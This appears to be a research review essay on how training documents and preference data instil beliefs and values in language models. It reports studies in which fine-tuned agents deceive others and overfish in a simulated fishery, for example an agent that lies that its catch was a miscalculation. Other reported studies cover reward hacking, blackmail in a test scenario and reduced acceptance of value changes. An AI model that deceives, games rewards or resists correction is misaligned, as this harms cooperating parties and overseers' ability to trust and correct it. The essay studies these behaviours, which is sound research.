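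With no information about the other player's past behaviour, the prosocial model sent $5.5 on average and the antisocial model $4.1. The prosocial model was expected to send more than the antisocial one, but the original model sent only $3.5, so training a model to judge people negatively had apparently made it entrust them with more money.

The models' transfers also don't match their forecasts. In another set of questions, the original model forecast that a stranger would return $11.30 if it sent the full $10, which would be a gain, but it sent $1.54. The antisocial model forecast a return of $9.73, which would be a loss, but sent $3.47. Kumar and colleagues asked for the forecast and the decision in separate conversations, so neither model had its forecast in context when it decided. Even so, if a belief about people's honesty determined the transfers, the model that expected less back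 should have sent less.

OLMo showed a different mismatch. Its antisocial version sent a stranger $1.1, less than the original's $2.3 and the prosocial version's $3.4. But it predicted a return of $13.2, slightly more than the prosocial version's $12.6. In both families the prosocial model gave more than the antisocial one, but how they compared with the original model depended on the family.

Differences in trust were clearer when the researchers supplied a record of ten earlier exchanges. In some games, a random device instead of a person determined how much to return, and its record was the same as the person's. The table gives the average amounts the Qwen models sent.

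| Who decides the return, and their record | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI-assistant user, generous | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device, generous | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial model sent half as much to an AI-assistant user as to another person with the same generous record. It also sent almost nothing to a person with an exploitative record but most of its money to a device with the same record. General pessimism should have made it cautious about the device too, so the pattern fits much better with a belief about people, and about chatbot users in particular.

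These choices don't show careful reasoning, though. The antisocial model sent more than either of the other models to a device that had returned little in the past, which made it a poor investment. The prosocial model sent nothing to a person with three exploitative exchanges on record, but $4.3 to a person with ten. In OLMo, the antisocial version also sent more to the exploitative device ($3.5) than to the exploitative person ($1.5), but the prosocial version sent the device even more ($6.5).

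### Suspicion in ordinary requests

The antisocial model's beliefs had a much larger effect on how it interpreted everyday requests. Kumar and colleagues used a dataset that words each task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious way. The antisocial model attributed bad intentions to 78% of the benign requests, while the original model and the other three fine-tuned models did so for at most 2%. For ambiguous requests, the antisocial model did so 99% of the time and the other models at most 23%.

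The researchers then showed the models five earlier requests from the same user, which suggested either a prosocial or an exploitative purpose. The antisocial model was equally suspicious of an ambiguous request with either history. The other fine-tuned models were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to attribute bad intentions to the request when the history was exploitative than when it was prosocial.

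The antisocial model also described users differently in free text. In one request for advice, a woman asks whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a car repair, since she has already done a lot for him that year. The original model described her as feeling unappreciated and seeking balance, while the antisocial model described her as using the situation for "emotional leverage".

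On a scale from 0 for refusing to 1 for helping directly, the model's score fell slightly for benign requests, from 0.87 to 0.79, but rose from 0.03 to 0.27 for malicious ones. It also helped with malicious requests more after an exploitative history than after a prosocial one. If the model had only learned that users are dangerous, we would expect it to become a more cautious assistant.

A belief about users doesn't explain this behaviour by itself. The model may have learned to treat exploitation as normal and helping with it as part of an assistant's job. It may also have taken on an exploitative character, which could explain some of the behaviour. It scored far higher on tests of traits such as Machiavellianism and showed signs of the broad change that researchers call emergent misalignment. There is still strong evidence that the model inferred a claim about users.

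### Sharing a lake

Kumar and colleagues also tested cooperation in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, and each is told to maximise its long-term income. Every month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If S is the stock and H is the total catch, the next month's stock is

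min(100, 2(S − H))

From a full lake, the agents can catch 10 tons each every month without reducing the stock. The simulation lasts up to 12 months.

The fine-tuned models sometimes wrote articles instead of playing, so the researchers first trained every model, including the original, briefly with reinforcement learning on an unrelated formatting task. Groups of five original models kept the lake going for the full 12 months in all five runs. When one antisocial model replaced an original, none of the 15 groups lasted 12 months, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. When one prosocial model replaced an original, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months.

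The antisocial agent caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the others caught 10. In every run, its private plan for that month included misleading the others. It later exceeded its own stated limit in 32 of the 39 cases where the researchers could check.

One run shows how the agent might have used what it had learned. An antisocial agent named Luke caught 25 tons in the first month, then agreed with the others on a limit of 15. In a private plan for the second month, Luke wrote that the participants' main goal was "to secure an unfair edge over others", and called the agreement a tool for manipulation. Luke asked for 25 tons again, got the 24 that were left, and told the others it had been a miscalculation.

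The training documents made this claim about chatbot users, and here the model applied it to fishermen and used it as a reason to cheat. A simple association between users and something unpleasant would not give the model that reason. However, the plan may partly repeat training text. In one group made up entirely of antisocial models, two agents interrupted the discussion of fish to explain the hidden motive behind a nonexistent user's request for a summary.

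Groups of five prosocial models did worse than groups of five originals. Of the 15 prosocial groups, 6 lasted 12 months, so prosocial training did not make the model better at managing the lake. Antisocial groups lasted 1.1 months on average. In OLMo, one antisocial agent again prevented every group from lasting, but all 15 fully prosocial groups also failed, as did two of the five groups of original models. The damage from a single antisocial agent therefore replicated better than the benefits of prosocial training.

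Another possible explanation is that the antisocial documents taught the model how AI assistants behave. Kumar and colleagues tested this by rewriting the antisocial documents to remove most descriptions of assistants' behaviour. A model trained on the rewritten documents still endorsed the antisocial account and ruined every fishery it joined. As a second test, they trained a model on documents about misaligned AI. This model endorsed the antisocial account only 8% of the time, and 5 of the 15 groups it joined lasted 12 months. It still overfished in most runs, but none of its private plans included misleading the others.

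### Stories of luck and misfortune

Neither test controls for tone. The antisocial documents make a claim about how people treat each other, but they are also unpleasant, and a model might become suspicious or selfish from training on a lot of unpleasant text. To separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the tone, Kumar and colleagues needed documents that were just as negative but made no such claim.

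Their first attempt used real accounts of accidents and crimes, but these were so dispassionate that the model trained on them wrote replies as positive as the original model's. So they generated stories in which something good or bad happens by chance, and instructed the writing model to express emotions such as delight or grief. In one pair, a late frost just misses a vineyard in one story and kills every bud in the other. No person could cause the event, make it worse or relieve it. The stories took the form of diaries, letters, memoirs and other genres in which people usually express emotion.

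Another model checked that each story met these conditions. On a valence scale from −2 to +2, it rated a sample of 300 fortune stories at 1.63 and a sample of 300 misfortune stories at −1.69. In more than 98% of these stories, the emotion was directed at circumstances rather than people. The researchers also deleted the sentence "there was no one to blame" and its variants, which had appeared in 64% of the misfortune stories.

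They then trained one Qwen model on each set, using about as much text as before. The last row of the table shows how strongly each model preferred tasks that help the user over tasks that benefit itself. Zero means no preference.

| Measure | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial | Fortune | Misfortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money sent with no record | $3.5 | $5.5 | $4.1 | $3.4 | $2.5 |
| Benign requests seen as ill-intentioned | at most 2% | at most 2% | 78% | about 0% | about 0% |
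| Descriptions of users that mention manipulation, deception or similar | 5% | 8% | 36% | 4% | 4% |
| Preference for helping the user over itself | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The misfortune model did not acquire the antisocial beliefs or the suspicion. It endorsed the four accounts of users about as often as the original model did, and it judged users' intentions in much the same way. Very sad text was evidently not enough to produce these effects, so something else in the antisocial documents must have produced them, probably their claim about people.

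But the misfortune model sent less money than any of the others. It predicted a return of about $11, like the original, so it doesn't seem to have learned that people are dishonest. In further questions, it sent between $1.2 and $1.9 to both people and AI-assistant users, while the original sent between $3.3 and $3.8. It also gave less in a version of the game where the other player could not return anything. This looks more like a general tendency to keep money than distrust of anyone in particular.

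Valence could account for a good part of the difference between the prosocial and antisocial models' transfers. The prosocial model sent $1.4 more than the antisocial model, and the fortune model sent $0.9 more than the misfortune model, a gap about two thirds as large. But the controls had only one training run each, and results from this game vary considerably between runs. In the related set of questions where the antisocial model sent $3.47, the standard error across its three runs was $1.22, so a difference of a dollar between two single runs might be due to chance.

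Valence may also have affected one belief. When asked how people treat AI assistants, the original model gave a probability of 0.37 to the answer that people manipulate and coerce them, while the misfortune model gave it 0.52. However, this is a single question, and the fortune model's answers also changed. Both controls also had a weaker preference for helping the user than the original did, which suggests that extra training accounts for some of that change regardless of emotion.

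The antisocial model's suspicion could still come from a bare association. The antisocial documents put words like "deceit" next to "users", whereas the misfortune stories put unpleasant words next to frost and illness. We would not expect an association with frost and illness to make the model suspicious of users. The control therefore rules out a general effect of negative text on suspicion, but not an effect of negative words about a particular group.

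A better control for this purpose would insult chatbot users without making any claim about their motives. It could describe them as tiresome, ugly or dull. If a model trained on such text also saw bad intentions in benign requests, a bare association would be a serious explanation. Until someone tries this, the best evidence against that explanation is that the antisocial model's behaviour follows the content of the claim in some detail. For example, the model treats a person and a device with the same record very differently.

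### Comparing beliefs of the same valence

Another way to separate valence from claims is to compare several negative beliefs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, did this with beliefs about oneself. They trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set expressed one of six beliefs: that the speaker is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or one of the three opposites.

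The researchers tested the models on a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. If a model trained on the thoughts of an incapable person learned only to be negative, it should choose the three negative replies about equally often, so the reply that matched its training would make up about a third of its negative choices.

Across the ten models, the trained belief made up 46% to 52% of choices with the same valence. Wu and colleagues then tried to predict how the replies of a model left out of the analysis would change. Valence alone explained 30% of the variation, and adding the trained belief raised this to 40%. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for the trained belief was 0.36, about twice the coefficient of 0.18 for valence.

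The separation was imperfect, as models trained on the thoughts of an unlovable person moved further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable". Clinicians also found these two hard to tell apart. The trained belief could also affect unrelated behaviour. Models trained to sound incapable were three to six times as likely as models trained to sound capable to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously answered correctly.

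This experiment gives better evidence than the misfortune stories do that models learn more than valence, because the texts it compared had the same valence and subject. It doesn't show how a model judges other people's actions, since the trained beliefs were mainly about the speaker. The reactions also gave the model a character to imitate, so the result may reflect what the model inferred about the speaker as much as any claim it inferred.

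### Changing the character or the emotion directly

Kumar and colleagues looked for an inferred character inside their models. Earlier researchers had found a direction in Qwen3-32B's activations, the Assistant Axis, that separates its normal assistant persona from other roles it can play. All four fine-tuned models had shifted away from the assistant end of this axis, the antisocial model furthest.

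To limit this drift, the researchers used activation capping. If h is the model's activation, v is a direction of length 1 pointing away from the assistant persona, and τ is the permitted limit, the capped activation is

h′ = h − max(0, v · h − τ) v

If the activation's component along v is 5 and the limit is 3, capping subtracts 2. If the component is below 3, the activation doesn't change. Capping did not weaken the models' belief in what they had been taught. It lowered the prosocial model's average transfer from $5.78 to $5.55 and the antisocial model's from $4.01 to $3.29, so the gap between them grew.

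The difference between the prosocial and antisocial models also lined up with specific characters, with caregivers and altruists at one end and saboteurs and spies at the other. But steering the models along a combined persona direction changed transfers by at most $0.09, while the gap between the two models was $1.66. This is evidence against a change of character along these directions explaining the transfers. The models could still store the character in some other way. The tests also measured only beliefs and transfers, not the willingness to help with malicious requests or the deception in the fishery.

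The researchers tested emotion in the same way. They combined directions for anger, disgust, fear and sadness, subtracted the direction for joy, and steered the models along the resulting direction. Shifts of up to four times the natural difference between the prosocial and antisocial models changed transfers by at most $0.13. Much stronger steering had larger effects and eventually reversed the order of the two models, but by then the activations were far outside their normal range.

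Other models respond more strongly to valence. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models describe two imaginary places with meaningless labels such as "Zone K7". While a model processed the text about one zone, the researchers added a pleasant or unpleasant direction to its activations. They then stopped adding it and asked the model to choose a zone. The hidden valence reliably affected the choice in five of the seven models, even when the text was identical and only the model's stored internal computations differed.

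This resembles evaluative conditioning in people. The label gained a positive association that nothing in the text justified, and that association influenced the model's behavior. The effect was nearly absent in the one pretrained model tested and emerged mostly when its developers trained it on preferred and rejected answers. However, Berg and Kaiser created the association within a conversation, so their result does not show that training text has the same kind of effect on a model's parameters.

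One of the two models without a robust effect was Qwen3-32B, in which Kumar and colleagues found that moderate emotion steering changed almost nothing. Their result may therefore reflect Qwen3-32B more than language models in general. The same steering test would be more informative in a model whose choices are known to respond to hidden valence.

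## Documents that pair AI assistants with compassion for animals

While Berg and Kaiser created an association inside a conversation, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to create one through training in *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on synthetic documents that connect AI assistants with empathy for animals, then measured how much concern for animals its answers showed. Researchers call this kind of training midtraining because it would normally happen between pretraining and post-training.

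### What the documents contained

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents from a template that combined 50 institutions, 40 subjects, eight formats (such as policy memos and news articles) and seven lines of argument (such as economic efficiency). The standard template also included a supposed Berkeley finding that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest develop empathy for other species on their own.

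In a post about the project, *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh explain that the documents present concern for animals as something competent institutions take for granted, without telling the reader to share it. The documents repeat phrases like "welfare considerations" and "optimal outcomes" across many subjects, so the model sees the same pairing in different contexts. One memo to a city planning commission credits empathetic AI systems with 92% accuracy in habitat simulations and reports that Singapore's Gardens by the Bay reduced the displacement of urban foxes by 65%.

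The number of documents varied between experiments. The main comparison used about 2,500, a comparison with a control used 2,700, and a test of AI identity used 5,400. The 3,000 in the paper's abstract is probably the rounded size of the published dataset.

### Scores before and after further training

Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote their own benchmark, Animal Norms In Moral Assessment, or ANIMA (originally the Animal Harm Benchmark). Its 26 questions describe practical problems, such as how a city might relocate foxes from a park. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite grades each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, for example whether it considers the animals' interests. The score is the average of these grades. A model that refuses to discuss the problem scores badly.

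The main comparison used two copies of instruction-tuned Llama. One was trained on the documents, and the other on a similar number of pro-animal questions and answers. Both were then trained on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals.

| Later training | Animal documents | Animal questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
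| 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first model saw 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second only 0.19 million, so the first model's large initial lead does not show that documents teach values better than dialogues do. The second model's score rose by 10 percentage points between 2,500 and 5,000 unrelated examples, so ANIMA seems to partly measure how well a model answers questions in general.

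The model in the right-hand column had also been trained to favour animals, so the last row does not show that later training erased the value. For a control without such training, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on 2,700 documents about urban density, written with the same procedure. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, a model first trained on 2,700 animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%. Some of the effect therefore survived, even though about the same amount of later training had closed the gap in the table.

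### People and invented creatures

The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people than the urban-density documents did. The questions about people included how to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside an office. In their post, Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute the gain of 11 percentage points to these questions, but that gain was measured on ANIMA. The paper doesn't give exact scores for the questions about people, but it reports that the difference was significant both before further training (p = 0.007) and after it (p = 0.009).

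This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds. Only five questions concerned human compassion, and both models' answers often drifted into gibberish. The later training apparently lasted just 100 steps, a fifth of what the models in the ANIMA comparison received. The documents may also have taught concern for people more directly than intended. One sample is a news article about "welfare-conscious" technology companies that, as printed, doesn't mention animals, so a model could reasonably take it to be about human welfare.

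ANIMA includes a question about the Klyr, invented crustacean-like creatures that live on deep-sea vents and signal with light, to test whether compassion extends to unfamiliar beings. In it, a marine biologist asks whether to bring dozens of them back to a laboratory. The baseline model advised balancing the research needs against the risks, while the compassion-trained model put the creatures' well-being first and recommended non-invasive study. This is only one pair of answers, but the documents could hardly have taught the model anything about the Klyr.

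The documents did not make the model attribute feelings to things that only resemble sentient beings. Both models in the main comparison scored perfectly on control questions about such things. However, the animal model gave significantly less actionable advice than the urban-density control.

### The model that wrote the documents

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also had three models write documents from the same template, then trained a separate copy of Llama on 1,000 documents from each. The copy trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7% on ANIMA, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's documents and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. They suggest that Gemini's broad training in following instructions preserved more ethical nuance, whereas the developers of the other two models had focused on speed or reasoning.

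A simpler explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the judge, and might have given higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. Each score came from only one training run. If the difference persists with other judges, it would mean that documents written from the same instructions can teach noticeably different values, because the model writing them adds something the template does not specify.

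### A pairing, a claim or a self-description

Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe their method as creating "statistical co-occurrence rather than moral instruction". The documents do avoid giving orders, but they make many claims. According to one, projects that measure animal welfare achieve 2.5 times the long-term species survival of conventional conservation. A model that learned this would have a practical reason to recommend such projects, even if it had acquired no compassion. The documents also describe what helpful, harmless and honest assistants are like, and Llama's post-training had taught it to be one.

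The tests proposed for the Harrow Dam would work here too. If the model's concern for animals rests on a claim about humane methods, it should weaken when a user asks the model to assume that the cruel method works best. If the concern rests on the model's description of itself, it should weaken when a user tells the model to answer as a pest controller.

There is some evidence that documents describing AI assistants as empathetic make a model more compassionate. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared two sets of 5,400 documents, one that attributed empathy to AI assistants and one that praised welfare-conscious methods without mentioning AI. The first set made the model noticeably more compassionate. But its template also mentioned empathy for non-human entities, while the other referred only to "welfare considerations", and this could also explain the result. Reminding the model that it was a helpful,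 harmless and honest assistant increased its compassion only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, but contained no examples of it. Such documents could make the behaviour more or less common, so a description of an assistant can evidently affect how a model acts.

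Another possibility is that the subject of the documents matters more than what they claim about it. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, one copy of a model similar to o4-mini was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the two copies performed similarly on most chat tests of alignment, and neither did worse than a copy that wasn't trained on the documents. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment more salient to the model. A similar effect could raise scores on ANIMA, since one of its criteria is whether an answer mentions large-scale harm to animals when the question doesn't raise it. A model that merely brought up animals more often would score higher.

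The urban-density control cannot show which feature of the documents raised the ANIMA score, because its own documents are about a different subject. A better experiment would use several sets of documents in which the key phrases appear equally often. One set could mention assistants and empathy for animals together without relating them, as in the minutes of a meeting that discussed a chatbot and then an animal shelter. A second could claim only that humane methods work better, a third only that assistants develop empathy, and a fourth that assistants are indifferent to animals. If the minutes raised the score as much as the original documents did, a bare pairing would be enough. If the documents about indifferent assistants also raised it that much, the subject alone would be enough, whatever the documents claimed about it. The experiment would also need a control for the documents' upbeat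 tone, like Kumar and colleagues' stories of luck and misfortune.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh run Compassion in Machine Learning, an organisation that aims to make AI more compassionate towards animals, which is the outcome they measure. They developed the benchmark alongside the training method, and nobody had checked the judge's marks against those of human experts. These are reasons to want a replication with someone else's questions, but they don't make the scores wrong. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also openly reported the loss of the initial lead.

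### Whether values from documents survive later training

The kind of later training seems to matter. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B midtrained on 3,000 compassion documents. The model scored 60.2% on 30 English questions from a newer version of ANIMA. It scored 35.7% after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, and 65.2% after fine-tuning on 5,000 programming examples. Reinforcement learning with only 1,500 examples reduced the score to 15.4% for helpfulness and 30.3% for programming.

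The helpfulness data may have made the model worse in general, rather than actively displacing compassion as Seawell and colleagues conclude. The model passed 56% of the control questions before this training, 22% after it, and 78% after training on programming data instead. Results on a broader test of moral reasoning were inconsistent. On the same 67 English questions, the model trained on programming data led by 25.5 percentage points in one run and 2.8 in another. The researchers also did not put an ordinary Llama through the same fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 35.7% came from the documents. The reinforcement learning result conflicts with the earlier AI-identity experiment, in which fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion but reinforcement learning did not.

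The results of larger experiments also disagree. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on positive text about AI remained better aligned than baselines after identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded because they had added documents to an already instruction-tuned model. This can't be the whole explanation, because their AI-identity experiment and the study by Seawell and colleagues both started from a pretrained model, and compassion fell sharply in both. The amount of text may matter more. OpenAI's documents, which came from the *Alignment Pretraining* dataset, contained about 340 million tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as the compassion dataset.

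Yet OpenAI found that even this much text had little lasting effect outside questions resembling the documents. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues had more success at Anthropic, as they report in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants it to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, and improvements from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

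The experiments differ partly in whether later training supported the documents. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. In Anthropic's tests of Model Spec Midtraining, the method behind the cheese experiment, the later training examples demonstrated behaviour explained in the documents. Models trained on the documents first did better than models that skipped them, whether the later training used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

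A small number of conflicting examples can have a large effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter that ignores cost, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice and the cheapest choice later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones in which profit came first reduced this to 13%.

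The model could still recall the charter, and its answers favored rules over profit about as often as before. A test made up only of questions, such as ANIMA, would not have detected the change. A model could therefore keep a high ANIMA score while booking the cheapest livestock transport available, or lose that score because it had become worse at conversation.

These studies mostly concern fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning largely set the values of the Llama and Qwen models it tested, and that later training on preferred and rejected answers changed those values only slightly. A value that survives supervised fine-tuning may therefore have a good chance of surviving preference training, at least when the preferences don't target it.

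### Attitudes nobody intended

Training works the same way whether or not anyone means to teach an attitude. Suppose thousands of engineering reports mention the villagers near the Harrow Dam only as a source of delay. No author wrote that villagers don't matter, and each may have been writing only about the schedule. A model could still learn to treat villagers as obstacles, much as a model trained on the compassion documents learned concern for animals from memos about city planning.

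Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude similarly learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly, and fell back on that expectation in situations its safety training didn't cover. In a test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove that science fiction was the original cause.

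An unintended association could also stay hidden until a prompt triggers it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh imagine a model that learned during pretraining to link compassion with being unprofessional. Developers could train it to be compassionate in conversation, but it might become callous when a company told it to act professionally.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own documents may have had a side effect of this kind. The animal model seemed to defer less to users and was more reluctant to accept changes to its values, although the documents were about neither. Scores on a standard test of whether a model accepts correction barely changed, from 0.365 to 0.367. Brazilek and Tidmarsh noticed the difference only because their human-compassion benchmark happened to include questions about it.

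## Preference data that carry values along with other features

When developers train an assistant on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the data don't record why a rater preferred one. Suppose raters prefer a well-written answer that condemns the Harrow Dam to a clumsy one that defends it. A model trained on their choices could learn to write well, to condemn the dam, or both.

### A value and a style that always go together

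In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which of two such lessons models draw from a user's choices. In their examples, a user might always pick an AI system that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that promotes justice and speaks informally. These choices fit a preference for avoiding harm and a preference for formality equally well. The researchers then swapped the pairing and asked the model to predict whether the same user would choose harm avoidance in informal language or justice in formal language.

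The score is the deep value generalisation rate, the share of test questions on which the prediction follows the value:

rate = (predictions that follow the value) / (all predictions)

A model that always follows the value scores 1, a model that always follows the superficial feature scores 0, and random guessing gives 0.5.

In one trial, the user is choosing software to review contracts. The first option adapts to how people use it and tries to minimise harm to those involved, but may leave past errors uncorrected. The second always works the same way and reliably corrects its errors. There are 5, 20 or 40 examples, and the user picks the first kind in all of them. The test question then offers one tool that minimises harm but never adapts, and another that corrects its errors and does adapt. The model's prediction of the user's choice shows whether it has followed the value (the first tool)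 or the superficial feature (the second).

The nine models averaged a rate of 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. Size made little difference. Within pairs of models from the same family, the rates differed by 0.07 on average, and the smaller model did better in three of the five pairs. Telling the models to generalise from the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because they often focused on the superficial features when reasoning.

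The number of examples had almost no effect, as probability theory would predict. Each example is equally likely under both explanations, so further examples leave their relative probability unchanged:

P(value | examples) / P(style | examples) = P(value) / P(style)

The benchmark therefore measures which explanation a model favours in advance. The examples appeared only in the prompt, so no parameters changed. A model trained on the same choices might learn something different.

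A low rate isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone buying software may well care whether it adapts to them. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants which value a user held, 91% of the participants' predictions matched it. But the researchers did not ask participants to infer the value from examples and then answer the swapped questions, so we don't know whether people would score above 0.5. The models are also old, and the newest dates from April 2025.

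### Mixing the opinions of two groups

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, changed models' parameters. They took multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans and, for each of three pairs of groups, kept those on which the two groups' majority answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

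The researchers trained models on half the questions, each reworded 25 ways, which gave 2,500 examples for the comparison of parties. They made eleven versions of the data, with the share of examples favouring the first group's answer ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

The training method also varied. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question (eight here), and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some had no further training, some continued with DPO or GRPO, and others went through both, in either order. The earlier stages normally used balanced data, so any strong preference had to come from the last stage.

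If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which a model gives the majority answers of the first and second groups, then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

An agreement of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally. Amplification measures how far agreement exceeds the imbalance in the data. If p is the first group's share of the examples, then

amplification = agreement − p, when p > 0.5

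amplification = p − agreement, when p < 0.5

Suppose 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer, and the trained model gives that answer to 85 questions, the Republican answer to 13 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement is 85/98, or 0.87, and its amplification is 0.17.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B and the two parties. Amplification is in percentage points, averaged over the unbalanced mixtures that included both groups' answers. The last column comes from a separate test in which models started with preferences of different strengths, and the researchers tried every final-stage mixture to restore equal agreement.

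| Training | Amplification, questions covered in training | Amplification, other questions | Starting models that no final mixture could balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice in the last test) | +13.8 | −4.7 | 0 of 11 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 | at most 2 of 11 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 | at most 2 of 11 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 | 4 of 11 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 | 3 of 11 |

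The other models and groups generally showed amplification on covered questions too. It persisted when the researchers diluted the opinions with general training data, trained all the parameters, or started from models that were already assistants.

### Why the methods differ

Some of this amplification comes from the way the researchers recorded answers. Consider a question with two options, and let q be the probability that the model gives to the Democratic answer. The average SFT loss on that answer is

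−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = p, so a fully trained model would reproduce the proportions in the data. But the researchers counted only the model's most probable answer. If p and q are both 0.7 on every question, the model's probabilities match the data exactly, but its most probable answer is always the Democratic one, so its agreement is 1.

Liu and colleagues checked for this with a score based on the full distribution of answers, and still found amplification, though less of it. But the check compares the model with the real distributions of the two groups' answers, which are often close together. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans chose an answer, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 counts as agreeing completely with Democrats. The check could therefore indicate amplification in a model that had exactly reproduced a 70% share in its training data.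 Whether the model amplified that share or reproduced it matters little to users who see a single answer, because an answer that appears 70% of the time in the data can be the one they see nearly every time.

DPO can exaggerate the probabilities themselves. Let d be the amount by which the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have risen since DPO began. The loss for each pair is

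−log σ(βd), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A larger β holds the model closer to where it started. If a share p of the pairs prefers the Democratic answer, the average loss is lowest when

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. With 60% Democratic pairs, full training would multiply the odds of the Democratic answer by about 58. Balanced pairs would leave the odds unchanged, including any existing preference. Actual training stops before this point, but the results follow the same pattern.

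To test how well each method removes a preference, the researchers started from eleven SFT models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT, with a final mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic, could bring each model to equal agreement with both parties. After DPO on balanced data, the models stayed close to their original preferences, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach that balance. According to the formula, a model that favours the Republican answer by 99 to 1 would need about 61% Democratic pairs.

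Under GRPO, by contrast, the model learns nothing from a question if none of its eight answers chooses the rewarded option, because all eight then score the same. If two of them do choose it, those two score above average and become more likely. DPO tends to make a model very confident in its answers, so they vary less during a GRPO stage that follows. Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains why DPO followed by GRPO amplified the data so little. That combination was also among the least able to remove an existing preference.

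Two models that give similar answers can differ in how easily further training changes those answers. Among Llama models that favoured Democrats after three training stages, further fine-tuning on Republican answers flipped 28% of their Democratic answers if the first stage had also favoured Democrats, and 83% if it had favoured Republicans. A reversed preference may therefore persist in some form even when a test of the model's opinions no longer detects it.

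### Opinions on questions outside the training data

The effect was smaller on questions that the training data did not cover. Agreement changed with the mixture when the first group's share was between about 30% and 70%, and levelled off outside that range. Across all mixtures and methods, Llama's agreement on party questions averaged 36 percentage points away from equal for covered questions and 19 points for the others. For education questions, the figures were 37 and 9 points.

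We would expect this spread to new questions if a model had inferred a speaker. Party affiliation predicts a person's views on many subjects, so a model that has learned to answer some questions as a Democrat can guess how a Democrat would answer others. Education is usually a weaker guide to opinion, which would explain why the effect of training on graduates' answers spread less. But the covered and uncovered questions came from the same surveys, and some may concern related issues. A model could also have learned an opinion about one issue and applied it to another without inferring a speaker.

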